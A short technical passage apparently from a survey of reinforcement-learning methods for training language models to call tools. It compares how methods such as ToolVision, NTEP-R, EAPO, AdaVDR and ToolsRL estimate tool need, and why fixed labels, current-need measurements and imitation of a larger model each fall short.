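*ToolVision* and NTEP-R fix their labels before reinforcement learning, so the labels can become outdated. Suppose a question carries the 0.5 bonus in *ToolVision* because the model rarely answers it correctly without a tool. If training raises the model's accuracy without the tool to 95%, the bonus will still favour calling the tool as long as rollouts that use it are right more than 63% of the time. Under NTEP-R, a model that has learned a game's release date can still earn an extra 0.5 by searching for it.

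EAPO and AdaVDR avoid this by testing the current model, but current need can be misleading early in training. In the running example, need rises from −0.02 to +0.22 once the model writes its calls properly, so even a perfect measurement at the start would lead the model to skip a tool it should be learning to use. *ToolVision* has a related problem because it drops hard questions on which the model's early calls don't help.

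Using a more skilled model's calls to measure need wouldn't necessarily solve this. When Mao and colleagues trained their model on a larger model's successful rollouts, it copied the larger model's way of writing crop coordinates directly but couldn't place the crops accurately. Its score on V* fell from 77.5% to 59.7%. It is safer to let the model practise with the tool first, as in the two stages of ToolsRL, and measure need afterwards.
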